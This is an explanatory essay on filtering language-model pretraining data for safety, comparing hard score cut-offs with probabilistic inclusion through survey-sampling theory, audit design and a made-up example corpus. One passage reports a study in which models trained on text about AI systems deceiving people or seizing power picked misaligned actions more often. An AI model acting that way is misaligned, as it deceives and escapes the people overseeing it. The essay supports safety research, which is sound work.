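# Hard thresholds and probabilistic inclusion in filtering training data for safety

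## The two filtering rules and what a safety filter is for

Training-data filtering removes unwanted documents from the text a language model trains on. Most of that text is used in pretraining, a long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next word across hundreds of billions of words or more, largely from the web. Developers then fine-tune the model in shorter stages, using examples chosen to shape its answers. Developers have long filtered pretraining text for quality, discarding spam and garbled pages. A safety filter uses the same methods to remove text that could make the model harmful, such as abuse, pornography or instructions for making weapons.

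Such filters are now routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists removing sexual content and personal data from the pretraining corpus as part of the model's safety work, and detection tailored to individual harms as future work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work on pretraining data as a source of strong safeguards, but one that requires expensive, slow and error-prone experiments.

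A safety filter uses a classifier, a program trained to tell harmful text from harmless text, to give each document a numerical *score*. A higher score means the document is more likely to be harmful. Under a *hard threshold*, or cut-off, the developer keeps every document that scores below a fixed value and removes the rest. Under *probabilistic inclusion*, the developer keeps some documents with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which falls as the score rises. The choice between these rules matters most for *borderline documents*, whose scores lie in the range where harmful and harmless documents are mixed.

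Safety filters usually use a hard threshold. Probabilistic inclusion has mostly been used to filter for text quality, as in OpenAI's GPT-3, whose filter let some low-scoring web pages through at random. Most direct comparisons of the two rules are also about quality, so their results may not carry over to safety.

### From labels to a filtered corpus

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a filter they built at Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained a classifier by fine-tuning a small language model on text labelled harmful or harmless. They had no other labelled documents to test it on, so they generated some. The harmless examples were a language model's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. To produce the harmful ones, they used a version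 of the model without the usual refusals to answer questions from WMDP, a public test of weapons-related knowledge. They then scored every document in the corpus with the classifier, removed those above a threshold, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

A much larger model, prompted with a written definition of harm, had done slightly better on the generated test documents, but running it over the whole corpus would have cost too much. When the team used it as a second check on what the small classifier flagged, the trained model's knowledge of weapons rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the generated ones. Neither a hard threshold nor probabilistic inclusion can correct scores that rank documents badly.

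O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, started with better labels: 24,453 scientific papers with knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and 66,360 on general biology. Web pages seldom look like papers, so the team had a language model rewrite many of the papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added roughly 75,000 web documents that another model had labelled. They also screened documents against a list of 6,178 suspect terms before running the classifier. Only documents containing at least two of the terms went on to the classifier, so about 92% of the pretraining documents skipped it.

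On a labelled test set, this word list alone caught 98% of the harmful documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were harmful. The 98% is its *recall*, the share of harmful documents that a filter removes. The 44% is its *precision*, the share of removed documents that are harmful. A filter with low precision has a high *benign loss*, meaning it removes many harmless documents.

The value of a cut-off means little by itself. Chen and colleagues report their main result at a cut-off of 0.939. O'Brien and colleagues used 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents from a late stage of training; at 0.5, the filter removed 2%. If a score is *calibrated*, meaning that it equals the true share of harmful documents among those receiving it, a cut-off of 0.0105 removes documents even where only about one in a hundred is harmful. But ordinary classifier training doesn't guarantee calibration,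 and real scores can be far off. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a classifier put 4.7% of a large corpus at or above the score that the project treated as harmful. An audit of 975 documents that the classifier had predicted to be severe found that 2.7% were severe and 61% were benign. Typical mistakes included web-address lookups, search-engine spam, source code and safety data sheets. The project attached written reflections to the flagged documents instead of removing them, so false positives did little harm. A filter built on the same classifier would have removed them all, including useful documents such as the safety data sheets.

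### What developers want to keep out

Some filters aim at toxic style, such as insults, slurs and threats. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored each sentence of their training text with Detoxify, a classifier of abusive comments. This kind of toxicity lies in the wording and appears all over the web. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that filtering out toxic text also weakens a model's ability to recognise toxicity.

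When a filter instead targets hazardous knowledge, the developer wants the model to remain ignorant of one subject, the *forget domain*, while still learning others, the *retain domain*. The two are often closely related, as with weapons-related virology and vaccine virology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that whether a piece of data is harmful depends on its context.

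A newer target is text that depicts bad conduct, especially stories and discussions in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. The worry is that a model learns from such text how an AI behaves, and then behaves that way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with and without text about AI. Their word list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. On questions that offered one acceptable and one misaligned action, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned one 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. The list also caught general discussion of AI, so the drop cannot be attributed solely to removing depictions of bad conduct. Adding generated documents about well-behaved AI, with no filtering, lowered the rate to 9%.

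Filtering does not seem to work equally well against all of these. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works against precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not against a propensity such as toxicity, because a model needs no precise facts to be toxic. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) interpret the wider evidence in much the same way in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, but add that filters have also done poorly on niche scientific topics. They cite one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective even against hazardous knowledge, and they note that such cases are hard to compare because developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered.

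The filter's target therefore affects how much harm a borderline document can do. One more rude forum post among millions probably changes little, but a document containing a laboratory method that hardly any others describe might matter a good deal.

### Both rules as one function

Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, split every method of selecting data into a function that rates each document and a mechanism that turns the rating into a decision. The mechanism can be a simple yes or no, or it can be a probability. Both filtering rules fit this scheme. Write *s* for a document's score and π(*s*) for its *inclusion probability*, the chance that the developer keeps it. A hard threshold at *t* is a step:

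π(*s*) = 1 if *s* < *t*, and 0 if *s* ≥ *t*.

Probabilistic inclusion replaces the step with a slope. The simplest version is a ramp between two scores *a* and *b*:

π(*s*) = 1 if *s* ≤ *a*, (*b* − *s*)/(*b* − *a*) if *a* < *s* < *b*, and 0 if *s* ≥ *b*.

A smooth S-shaped curve would also work. As *a* and *b* move closer together, the ramp steepens, and in the limit it becomes a hard threshold. For a quality classifier, the probability of inclusion rises with the score instead of falling, because a high score marks a document worth keeping.

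Developers can also examine borderline samples more closely instead of choosing among them at random. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing fine-tuning data, accepts samples below one toxicity score, rejects those above another, and can send those in between to a language model for further assessment. The decision is still yes or no, but it is based on more information.

### An example corpus

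A made-up corpus of 1,000,000 documents makes the differences easier to see. It has five score bands, and 17,850 of its documents are harmful.

| Band | Scores | Documents | Harmful share | Harmful | Benign | π under the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0–0.2 | 900,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 899,100 | 1 |
| B | 0.2–0.4 | 60,000 | 2% | 1,200 | 58,800 | 1 |
| C | 0.4–0.6 | 25,000 | 20% | 5,000 | 20,000 | 0.5 |
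| D | 0.6–0.8 | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.8–1 | 5,000 | 95% | 4,750 | 250 | 0 |

The scores are not calibrated. Documents in band C score around 0.5, but only a fifth of them are harmful. Most of the borderline documents are in bands C and D. The ramp here uses one value of π for each band to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Rule | Documents removed | Harmful documents kept | Benign loss | Precision | Recall |
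|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0.6 | 15,000 | 7,100 | 4,250 | 72% | 60% |
| Cut-off at 0.4 | 40,000 | 2,100 | 24,250 | 39% | 88% |
| Ramp | 26,500 | 5,200 | 13,850 | 48% | 71% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.4 removes all of band C, which takes out 5,000 more harmful documents and 20,000 more benign ones. The ramp's totals fall between those of the two cut-offs, but it keeps about 1,000 documents from band D, roughly 600 of them harmful, while either cut-off would remove the whole band. The ramp's figures are averages. With a separate draw for each document, the number of harmful documents kept would usually be within about 85 of the average of 5,200.

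### What a chance of one in ten means in training

A developer can apply an inclusion probability of 0.1 to band D in several ways, which affect training differently. Suppose the model goes through the corpus four times, each pass being an *epoch*. If the developer samples once, before training, about 1,000 of the band's 10,000 documents stay and the model trains on each of them four times. If the developer resamples at every epoch, the model still trains on about 1,000 per epoch, but they are mostly different each time. The probability that a document is left out of all four samples is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the model trains on about 3,440 of the band's documents at least once. The developer can also keep all 10,000 documents in every epoch and multiply the training loss on each (the prediction error that training is meant to reduce) by 0.1.

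On average, all of these procedures give band D the same total weight. But the model trains at least once on about 600 of the band's 6,000 harmful documents with a single draw, 2,060 with redrawing and all 6,000 with the smaller weight. This difference could matter for a rare hazardous fact, though it may hardly matter for toxic style.

The evidence on redrawing comes from work on training speed, where the aim is to see more of the data. *InfoBatch* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared methods of training an image classifier on half of its data. Accuracy was 72.1% with a random half chosen once, 75.3% with a fresh random half at every epoch, and 78.2% with the full set. The literature on data pruning, including *OrderDP* (2026), calls selection before training *static* and selection during training *dynamic*. Qin and colleagues note that large language models usually train for few epochs.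 With a single pass over the corpus, drawing once and redrawing are the same.

Safety researchers already use smaller loss weights. One method that Korbak and colleagues tested gives a sentence less weight the more toxic it is. *Antibody* (2026) gives harmful examples a small weight during fine-tuning.

*Reweighting* is most often used to offset the removal of documents. It multiplies the loss on a kept document by a factor, commonly 1/π, so that the kept documents also represent those removed by the draw. Qin and colleagues did this to make training on part of the data match training on all of it, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimator in survey sampling uses the same division. In a safety filter, the factor would, on average, restore the influence that the ramp had removed from borderline documents. Large factors can also make training unstable. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting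 sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) gives a small example in which drawing documents in the right proportions produces the same average update to the model as reweighting them, but only drawing them reliably keeps training near the best solution.

### Corpus, objective and behaviour

The counts in the table describe which documents are still in the corpus. Anyone with access to the data and a way of labelling it can find this out without training a model, but the result depends on the labeller. The *dose* is the share of the training data that is unsafe according to a stated labeller. In the unfiltered example, the dose is 1.8% if the labeller is always right and 1.5% if it is the classifier itself with a cut-off at 0.6.

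Without a filter, training reduces the sum of the losses on all documents. With a filter, each document's loss is multiplied by π(*s*) on average, so a cut-off removes whole regions of the score range from the sum, while a ramp reduces their contribution. We can work out mathematically, before training, whether this biases the objective and how much the objective varies from one draw to the next.

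Measuring how a filter affects a model's behaviour requires training models. The cleanest experiment for a hard threshold is a *threshold sweep*, which trains one model at each of several cut-offs and keeps everything else the same. Removing more harmful text does not necessarily make a model less harmful. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* reports that adding text from the forum 4chan to the pretraining data made the base model steadily more toxic. But after a later step that steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on more 4chan text were less toxic, up to a point.

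## What survey sampling says about random and fixed selection

Survey statisticians worked out most of the theory of unequal inclusion probabilities long before developers filtered text for language models. They usually want to estimate a total, such as a region's coffee sales, from a sample in which large farms are more likely to appear than small ones. They are describing a population they can't examine in full, whereas a developer who filters a corpus wants to change it. Survey methods are therefore a good guide to measuring what a corpus contains, but using one of them in training would defeat the purpose of a safety filter.

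### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave a general way to handle samples whose members had unequal chances of selection. Suppose that each unit *i* in a population has a value *y*ᵢ, and that the statistician wants the total *T*, the sum of all the *y*ᵢ. In a corpus, *y*ᵢ could be 1 for a harmful document and 0 for a harmless one, which makes *T* the number of harmful documents. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* divides each sampled value by its inclusion probability and adds up the results:

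*T̂* = Σ *y*ᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the sampled units.

A sampled document that had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times, because on average nine such documents are left out for each one selected. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) describes a sampled unit as representing 1/π units of the population, where π is the unit's probability of selection.

The estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all the samples that the statistician could have drawn equals the true total. To prove this, let *I*ᵢ be 1 if unit *i* is in the sample and 0 if it isn't, so that the average value of *I*ᵢ is πᵢ. The sum can then run over the whole population, as in Kott (2006), *Delete-a-Group Variance Estimation for the General Regression Estimator Under Poisson Sampling*:

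E[*T̂*] = E[Σ *I*ᵢ*y*ᵢ/πᵢ] = Σ E[*I*ᵢ] *y*ᵢ/πᵢ

= Σ πᵢ*y*ᵢ/πᵢ = Σ *y*ᵢ = *T*.

The proof requires every πᵢ to be above 0, because no weight can make up for a unit that never enters a sample. Beyond that, the statistician only needs to know the probabilities. Even if a poor classifier set them, the estimate would still be right on average.

How close it comes in any one sample is another matter. Under *Poisson sampling* the statistician makes a separate random draw for each unit, as a developer would when applying the ramp from the previous section to each document independently. Each *I*ᵢ then has variance πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), and because the draws are independent, the variances add up:

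Var(*T̂*) = Σ (*y*ᵢ/πᵢ)² πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) = Σ *y*ᵢ²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ.

For this design, Kott cites the standard textbook, *Model Assisted Survey Sampling* (1992) by Särndal, Swensson and Wretman. Because πᵢ is in the denominator, a unit with a small inclusion probability can add a lot to the variance. A unit with *y* = 1 adds 1 if its inclusion probability is 0.5, 9 if it is 0.1, and 999 if it is 0.001. In the last case, the unit is absent from 999 samples in 1,000 and has a weight of 1,000 in the remaining one.

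Poisson sampling also has a random sample size, which adds variance. In *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, Skalnes and Oberst (2026) fix the size by adjusting the draw probabilities and then redrawing until the sample has the intended size. The adjustment keeps each unit's inclusion probability at its intended π. In a simulated population with a mean of 2, fixing the size cut the typical error by 26%. With a mean of 0, it made no real difference because an extra unit then adds nothing on average.

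Kott instead keeps the Poisson sample and corrects the estimate using a known total, such as the total area of farmland. The US National Agricultural Statistics Service adopted Poisson sampling for its main crop surveys partly because this correction works. Kott tested it on records of 19,951 farms in Puerto Rico, with samples of about 200 farms. The estimates of coffee sales were almost unbiased and typically about 19% away from the true total.

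### Basu's elephants

The classic objection to the estimator is a story by Basu (1971), reprinted as *The Circus Example*. A circus owner needs the total weight of 50 elephants but wants to weigh only one. An elephant named Sambo was of average weight three years ago, so the owner plans to weigh him and multiply by 50. The circus statistician protests that this can't give an unbiased estimate. They agree to pick an elephant at random, with a probability of 99/100 for Sambo and 1/4,900 for each of the other 49.

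They draw Sambo, and the owner is happy to multiply Sambo's weight by 50. But the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is only 100/99 times Sambo's weight, and the statistician loses the job. If they had drawn Jumbo, the biggest of the herd, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so the herd weighs 200 tonnes. The estimate is about 4 tonnes in 99 cases out of 100 and 19,600 tonnes in the remaining one. The average estimate is exactly 200 tonnes, but no possible sample gives an estimate near that.

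The sampling plan is mostly at fault. If the inclusion probabilities were proportional to the elephants' weights, *y*/π would be the same for every animal, and any sample of fixed size would give the exact total. Basu's plan instead gives a tiny probability to each of 49 elephants that together account for nearly all the weight. A corpus can have the same problem if many of its harmful documents are scattered among low-scoring text that auditors rarely sample.

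The statistician Jaroslav Hájek replied with a ratio. In its simplest form, the *Hájek estimator* divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights, then multiplies by the known number of units, *N*:

*T̂*ₕ = *N* × (Σ *y*ᵢ/πᵢ) / (Σ 1/πᵢ).

When the sample is a single elephant, the sampling weights cancel and the estimate is 50 times that elephant's weight, whichever elephant it is. Datta and Polson describe a more general form that uses a related quantity with a known total. The elephants' weights from three years ago would work well here. If Jumbo is sampled and has gained 5% since then, the estimate is the herd's old total plus 5%.

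Hájek's estimator has some bias, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) reports that under independent draws this bias shrinks in proportion to one over the expected sample size. Statisticians compare such estimators by *mean squared error*, the variance plus the square of the bias, and Hájek's is often lower. In Datta and Polson's simulations, with inclusion probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99 and samples of 100, the Horvitz–Thompson error was between 1.6 and 4.3 times the Hájek error.

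An estimator that ignored the inclusion probabilities did better than either in those simulations, but only because the probabilities were unrelated to the values. When Datta and Polson made the values rise with the inclusion probabilities, its estimates were too high. The two are usually related this way in filtering, because the score determines π and is supposed to track harm.

Datta and Polson point out in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) that Hájek's estimator isn't always the better choice. They cite a list from Särndal and colleagues of cases where it is, including when units with large values have small inclusion probabilities. People looking for harmful documents would usually do the opposite and sample high-scoring documents more heavily.

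*Weight trimming* is a cruder remedy. The statistician sets a maximum weight, say 100, and gives that weight to every unit whose 1/π is larger. This limits how much any single unit can distort the estimate. But if the values can't be negative, as with counts of documents, trimming can only lower the estimate, so it biases the result downward.

### Cut-off sampling in business surveys

Some surveys use a hard threshold. In *cut-off sampling*, a statistics office leaves out every business below a size limit, so their inclusion probability π is 0. Elisson and Elvers of Statistics Sweden admit in *Cut-off Sampling and Estimation* (2001) that this can look like "a dirty method". It is still common. In the United States, its users include the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Energy Information Administration (Yorgason, Lent and colleagues, *Cut-Off Sampling in Federal Establishment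 Surveys*).

If the office surveys every business above the limit and none below it, the estimate has no sampling variance. Benedetti, Bee and Espa (2010), in *A Framework for Cut-off Sampling in Business Survey Design*, explain that the estimate is still inaccurate because it is biased. Repeating the survey would give the same wrong answer. The bias depends entirely on the businesses left out, and the office needs outside information to estimate it because the sample contains nothing about them.

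Statisticians accept cut-off sampling mainly when the part left out is small. In the Swedish survey of mining and manufacturing that Elisson and Elvers studied, firms with fewer than ten employees made up about 75% of enterprises but only 5% of turnover. Statistics Canada's monthly manufacturing survey left out the establishments that accounted for the bottom 2% of shipments in each province. According to *Small area estimation methods under cut-off sampling* (Guadarrama, Molina Peralta and Tillé, 2020), Särndal and colleagues describe the method as typical where a few units dominate the total and no reliable list of the small ones exists.

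Small firms open and close quickly, so a list of them is expensive to maintain, and many don't answer surveys. Benedetti and colleagues argue that once errors from outdated lists and nonresponse are counted, leaving small firms out can make a survey more accurate. A letter replying to them, *Cut-off Sampling and Total Survey Error*, says this is often the most accurate option for very skewed business surveys, provided that the statistician uses a model to estimate the contribution of the omitted firms.

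The simplest model assumes that the missing firms contribute nothing. Elisson and Elvers tested two alternatives. Sweden's statistics office was considering raising its minimum firm size from 10 employees to 20, and tax records gave the true turnover of the firms this would exclude. The first model multiplied the number of employees in those firms by the turnover per employee of firms with 20 to 49 employees. The second added a correction for how the two size classes had differed in an earlier period. For makers of fabricated metal products, the first model was 8% off and the second 2%. For leather firms, both were more than 40% off. For textiles, the correction raised the error from 3% to 18%.

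Elisson and Elvers concluded that a single size limit doesn't suit every industry, and found that the number of employees was a weak measure of size. A few firms registered as having no employees had turnover typical of firms with 50 or even 500, often because of a recent reorganisation. Any size limit based on employee numbers would have dropped them. A score threshold makes the same kind of error in a corpus when a harmful document gets a low score.

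Benedetti and colleagues estimate the missing part from the last full census. They divide businesses into three groups: a *take-all* group that the office surveys completely, a *take-some* group that it samples, and a *take-nothing* group that it ignores. Let *C* and *S* be the totals of the take-all and take-some groups, and let *d* be the missing total as a fraction of *C* + *S*. Since nobody knows *d*, the office uses *d*₀, the same fraction in the last census:

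*T̂* = (1 + *d*₀)(*C* + *Ŝ*), with bias (*d*₀ − *d*)(*C* + *S*).

Here *Ŝ* is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of *S*. The bias depends on how far the small firms' share has shifted since the census.

They tried this on Italy's 2,211 slaughterhouses. The best plan was to survey all of the 280 in one group, sample 34 of another 208 and ignore the remaining 1,723. This required 314 slaughterhouses for a target precision of 1%, compared with 866 under the official design. But the plan depended heavily on the assumed bias. The number of slaughterhouses ignored fell from 2,183 at the smallest bias they tried to 667 at the largest. Guadarrama and colleagues compared several estimators for small areas and confirmed that models reduce the bias from cut-off sampling.

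The ramp has the same three groups. It takes everything in bands A and B, some of C and D, and nothing in E. A hard threshold has only a take-all group and a take-nothing group. Suppose an outside researcher receives only the filtered example corpus, with each document's π, and labels every document perfectly. The original corpus had 17,850 harmful documents. Under the cut-off at 0.6, the researcher would count 7,100 of them, with no sampling error. Under the ramp, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would average 13,100, because it misses the 4,750 harmful documents in band E. Its standard error would be about 243, which does not reflect that omission.

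The comparison with business surveys is weaker in two respects. First, a statistics office drops small firms because they contribute little to the total, but a safety filter removes documents predicted to contribute a lot of harm. Removing harmful content is the filter's purpose, so the unwanted gap is the benign content lost with it, and there is no general reason to expect that loss to be small. Second, developers have an advantage over statistics offices because they have the removed documents and can sample them at any time, so a hard threshold in the filter doesn't force them to use one in the audit.

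### Auditing the example corpus

A developer can't find out how many harmful documents the unfiltered example corpus contains by reviewing only what the filter flags, because harmful documents below the cut-off have no chance of being reviewed. With a cut-off at 0.6, the filter flags 15,000 documents, and a developer who reviewed all of them would find 10,750 of the 17,850 harmful ones. That is enough to calculate the filter's precision, which is 72%, but not its recall, which also depends on the 7,100 harmful documents the filter missed.

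*Determination of the threshold in cutoff sampling using response burden*, a paper on EU trade statistics, describes the usual requirement for a cut-off as a minimum coverage ratio, which is the share of the total that comes from the surveyed units. That ratio is 60% for this audit and was about 95% in the Swedish survey.

A random sample from every band gives a better estimate with far less work. The developer could review 500 randomly chosen documents from each of the five bands, 2,500 in all, and estimate the number of harmful documents in each band by multiplying the number found by the band's size divided by 500. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator with π = 500/900,000 in band A, 500/60,000 in band B, and so on.

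| Band | Harmful documents | Weight per review | Harmful found, on average | Standard error of band total | Reviews under Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1,272 | 1,346 |
| B | 1,200 | 120 | 10 | 374 | 397 |
| C | 5,000 | 50 | 100 | 443 | 473 |
| D | 6,000 | 20 | 300 | 214 | 232 |
| E | 4,750 | 10 | 475 | 46 | 52 |

The weights and averages in the table are for 500 reviews per band. The estimated total is unbiased, and its standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared band errors, about 1,415. A simple random sample of 2,500 documents from the whole corpus would give a standard error of about 2,645. The weights are essential because about 35% of the reviewed documents would be harmful, compared with 1.8% of the corpus.

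If the developer drew each document independently with the same probabilities, the standard error would rise to about 1,470, because the number of reviews per band would vary. Hájek's estimator would raise it further, to about 1,615, because it divides by an estimate of the corpus size. That estimate depends mostly on how many band A documents happen to be in the sample, which has very little to do with how many harmful documents there are.

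Band A contributes about 81% of the variance, although it holds only 5% of the harmful documents. About 61% of such audits would find no harmful document in it, and most of the others would find one, which adds 1,800 to the estimate. When an audit finds none, the usual formula understates the uncertainty, giving band A a standard error of zero and the whole estimate a standard error of about 620. Finding none in 500 is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with almost 5,400 harmful documents in the band.

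*Neyman allocation* spreads the reviews more efficiently. Elisson and Elvers state the rule that each group gets a sample proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its values. For a yes-or-no label, that standard deviation is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the harmful share. In the example, band A gets more than half of the 2,500 reviews and band E gets only 52, which reduces the standard error to about 1,050. Many developers would probably spend most of their effort on the highest scores instead, where the answer is already nearly certain.

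However, the developer needs to know the harmful shares in advance. A pilot sample could provide estimates, but a pilot of 500 documents in band A would usually find nothing harmful. A developer who took that result literally would set *p* to 0 and give the largest band no reviews, making the audit a cut-off sample again. The developer can avoid this by assuming some minimum harmful share for every band.

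Trimming the weights to a maximum of 600 would also reduce the typical error of the equal-split audit, including bias, from 1,415 to about 960. But the estimate for band A would average 300 instead of 900. In a safety audit, undercounting the harmful documents that the filter misses is the worse kind of mistake, so the unbiased estimate seems preferable despite its larger error.

Developers might also use the classifier's scores to set a separate probability for each document. Experiments by Skalnes and Oberst give some idea of how good the scores must be. They estimated approval of Donald Trump in a Pew survey with a predictor they had deliberately distorted, so that it put average approval at 0.65 when the truth was 0.30. The predictor still ranked respondents as well as before, but using it both to choose whom to sample and to adjust the estimate produced an 86% larger error than simple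 random sampling.

Smaller errors did less damage. A predictor trained on Californian incomes gave predictions that were 8% to 29% too high in four other states, where the same approach still beat simple random sampling by 15%. The audit of the classifier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* showed that classifier scores can be much further off. Sampling by band with reviewers' own estimates of *p* is safer, because it needs only a rough ranking from the classifier.

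All of this assumes the reviewers are always right. If they wrongly marked one harmless document in every thousand as harmful, the estimate for band A would double, from 900 to about 1,800. More reviews would not correct this error, so it may be worth having a second person check every harmful label in the lowest band.

### Why the same weights undo a safety filter

Reweighting applies the same 1/π factor to the training loss. If ℓᵢ is the model's loss on document *i*, the expected total is

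E[Σ *I*ᵢℓᵢ/πᵢ] = Σ ℓᵢ, summed over every document with πᵢ > 0.

This is the earlier proof with ℓ in place of *y*. The result is the loss on the original corpus, except for documents that had no chance of inclusion. Skalnes and Oberst use such weights to recover the answer that the full data would have given, but a developer applies a safety filter to avoid training on the full data.

The table gives the total weight of harmful and benign documents in the example corpus, averaged over draws. The dose here is the share of the total weight that belongs to harmful documents, as identified by a labeller who is always right.

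| Training data | Harmful weight | Benign weight | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 17,850 | 982,150 | 1.8% |
| Cut-off at 0.6 | 7,100 | 977,900 | 0.7% |
| Ramp | 5,200 | 968,300 | 0.5% |
| Ramp with 1/π weights | 13,100 | 981,900 | 1.3% |

The weights restore the equivalent of 13,600 of the 13,850 benign documents that the ramp removed. They also restore the equivalent of 7,900 harmful ones, leaving nearly twice the harmful weight that the cut-off at 0.6 would have left. Documents in the same band have the same π, so benign and harmful ones get the same weight. Only band E, where π is 0, stays out. An S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 0 would bring back even band E. At π = 0.01, about 48 of its 4,750 harmful documents would be kept, each with a weight of 100.

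The restoration holds only on average, and the model never sees the documents that the draw left out. In band D, it would train on about 600 harmful documents, each with ten times the normal weight. A laboratory method that appeared only in the other 5,400 would be absent from training, while any method described in the 600 would get ten times the emphasis.

Trimming the weights doesn't really solve the problem, because a document's average contribution is its inclusion probability multiplied by its weight. With a maximum weight of 2, band C returns to full strength and band D to a fifth of full strength, which gives a harmful weight of 8,300. A more lenient ramp with no weights would have given the developer the same average with less variance.

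Weights are still useful when a document can drop out for a reason unrelated to safety. Suppose a developer applies the ramp and then, to save computing time, keeps each remaining document with probability *q*, as in the reweighted pruning that Qin and colleagues studied. A document's overall inclusion probability is then π*q*. Weighting by 1/*q* corrects for the documents dropped to save computing time and leaves the safety filter's effect intact, while weighting by 1/(π*q*) also undoes the safety filter. To correct for one without the other, the developer has to record π and *q* separately for each document.

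## What theory says about training on documents chosen by score

A developer who leaves out the 1/π weights accepts that the filtered corpus will differ from the original, and must decide which documents to drop. Under fairly simple assumptions, the best rule for deciding is a hard threshold. Most arguments for probabilistic inclusion come from cases where one of those assumptions fails.

### The case for a cut-off

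Suppose every harmful document does the same amount of harm, every benign document does the same amount of good, and both add up across the corpus. Suppose also that the share of documents that are harmful never falls as the score rises. Then, for a given loss of benign documents, no rule leaves fewer harmful documents in the corpus than a cut-off does.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the equivalent result for statistical tests in 1933. They fixed the false alarm rate and worked out which test would detect the most real effects. In filtering, benign loss corresponds to the false alarm rate and recall to the detection rate.

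The proof is short. Let *h*(*s*) and *b*(*s*) be the numbers of harmful and benign documents with score *s*, and let *c* be the ratio of harmful to benign documents at the cut-off. The cut-off rule π* is then 1 where *h* < *cb* and 0 where *h* > *cb*. For any other rule π, at every score,

(π − π*)(*h* − *cb*) ≥ 0.

Where the cut-off keeps everything, neither factor can be positive, and where it removes everything, neither can be negative. Adding up over all scores gives

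Σ (π − π*)*h* ≥ *c* Σ (π − π*)*b*.

If the other rule keeps at least as many benign documents as the cut-off, the right-hand side is at least 0. The left-hand side is then also at least 0, so the other rule keeps at least as many harmful documents as the cut-off.

In the example corpus, the ramp has a benign loss of 13,850 and keeps 5,200 harmful documents. A cut-off with the same benign loss would remove bands D and E, which contain 4,250 benign documents, and enough of the top of band C to remove another 9,600, or 48% of that band's benign documents. If scores within band C carried no information, the cut-off would also remove 48% of its harmful documents, leaving 2,600 in the band and 4,700 in the whole corpus. If the harmful share rises with the score within band C, the cut-off keeps fewer than 4,700.

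The ramp does worse because it keeps 400 benign and 600 harmful documents from band D. Keeping 400 more benign documents from band C instead would add only 100 harmful ones.

Randomness has a small role when many documents have the same score, and removing all of them would exceed the target for benign loss while keeping all of them would fall short of it. The developer then has to remove only some, and can choose them at random. Any other method unrelated to the documents' content would work as well, so the randomness itself doesn't lower the expected harm.

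The best cut-off depends on how bad a harmful document is. If the damage from one harmful document equals the benefit from *k* benign ones, the developer should remove any document whose chance of being harmful exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). In the example, *k* = 1 removes bands D and E, *k* = 10 also removes C, and *k* = 100 also removes B. The cut-off of 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues used would correspond to a *k* of about 94 if their scores were calibrated.

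Documents differ in how much harm they do. The argument still works if the score ranks them by expected harm relative to expected benefit, but most classifiers only estimate the probability that a document is harmful. Such a classifier would rank a page with a 20% chance of containing an insult above one with a 2% chance of containing a workable weapon design.

### Diminishing returns

The assumption that benefits add up is also doubtful. *Data Pruning by Information Maximization* (2025) points out that scoring samples one at a time ignores overlap between them. If two identical samples get high scores, the second adds almost nothing once the first is in the training set.

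A simple model shows how this changes the best rule. Let *q* be the share that the developer keeps of one kind of text, such as forum posts about home chemistry. Suppose that the total benefit is *v*√*q*, so the first quarter of the posts provides half of the benefit, while the total harm is *hq*, in proportion to the number kept. The net benefit is *v*√*q* − *hq*. Its slope, *v*/(2√*q*) − *h*, reaches zero at

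*q* = (*v*/2*h*)²,

or the developer keeps everything if this is more than 1.

| Benefit of the full set, as a multiple of its harm | Best share to keep | Net benefit at the best share | Net benefit of keeping all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.06 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 56% | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The net benefits are in units of the harm the full set would do, and removing everything gives 0. By this formula, the ramp's inclusion probability of 0.5 for band C would be right if the band's total benefit were about 1.4 times its total harm. The probability of 0.1 for band D would be right if that band's total benefit were about 0.63 times its total harm.

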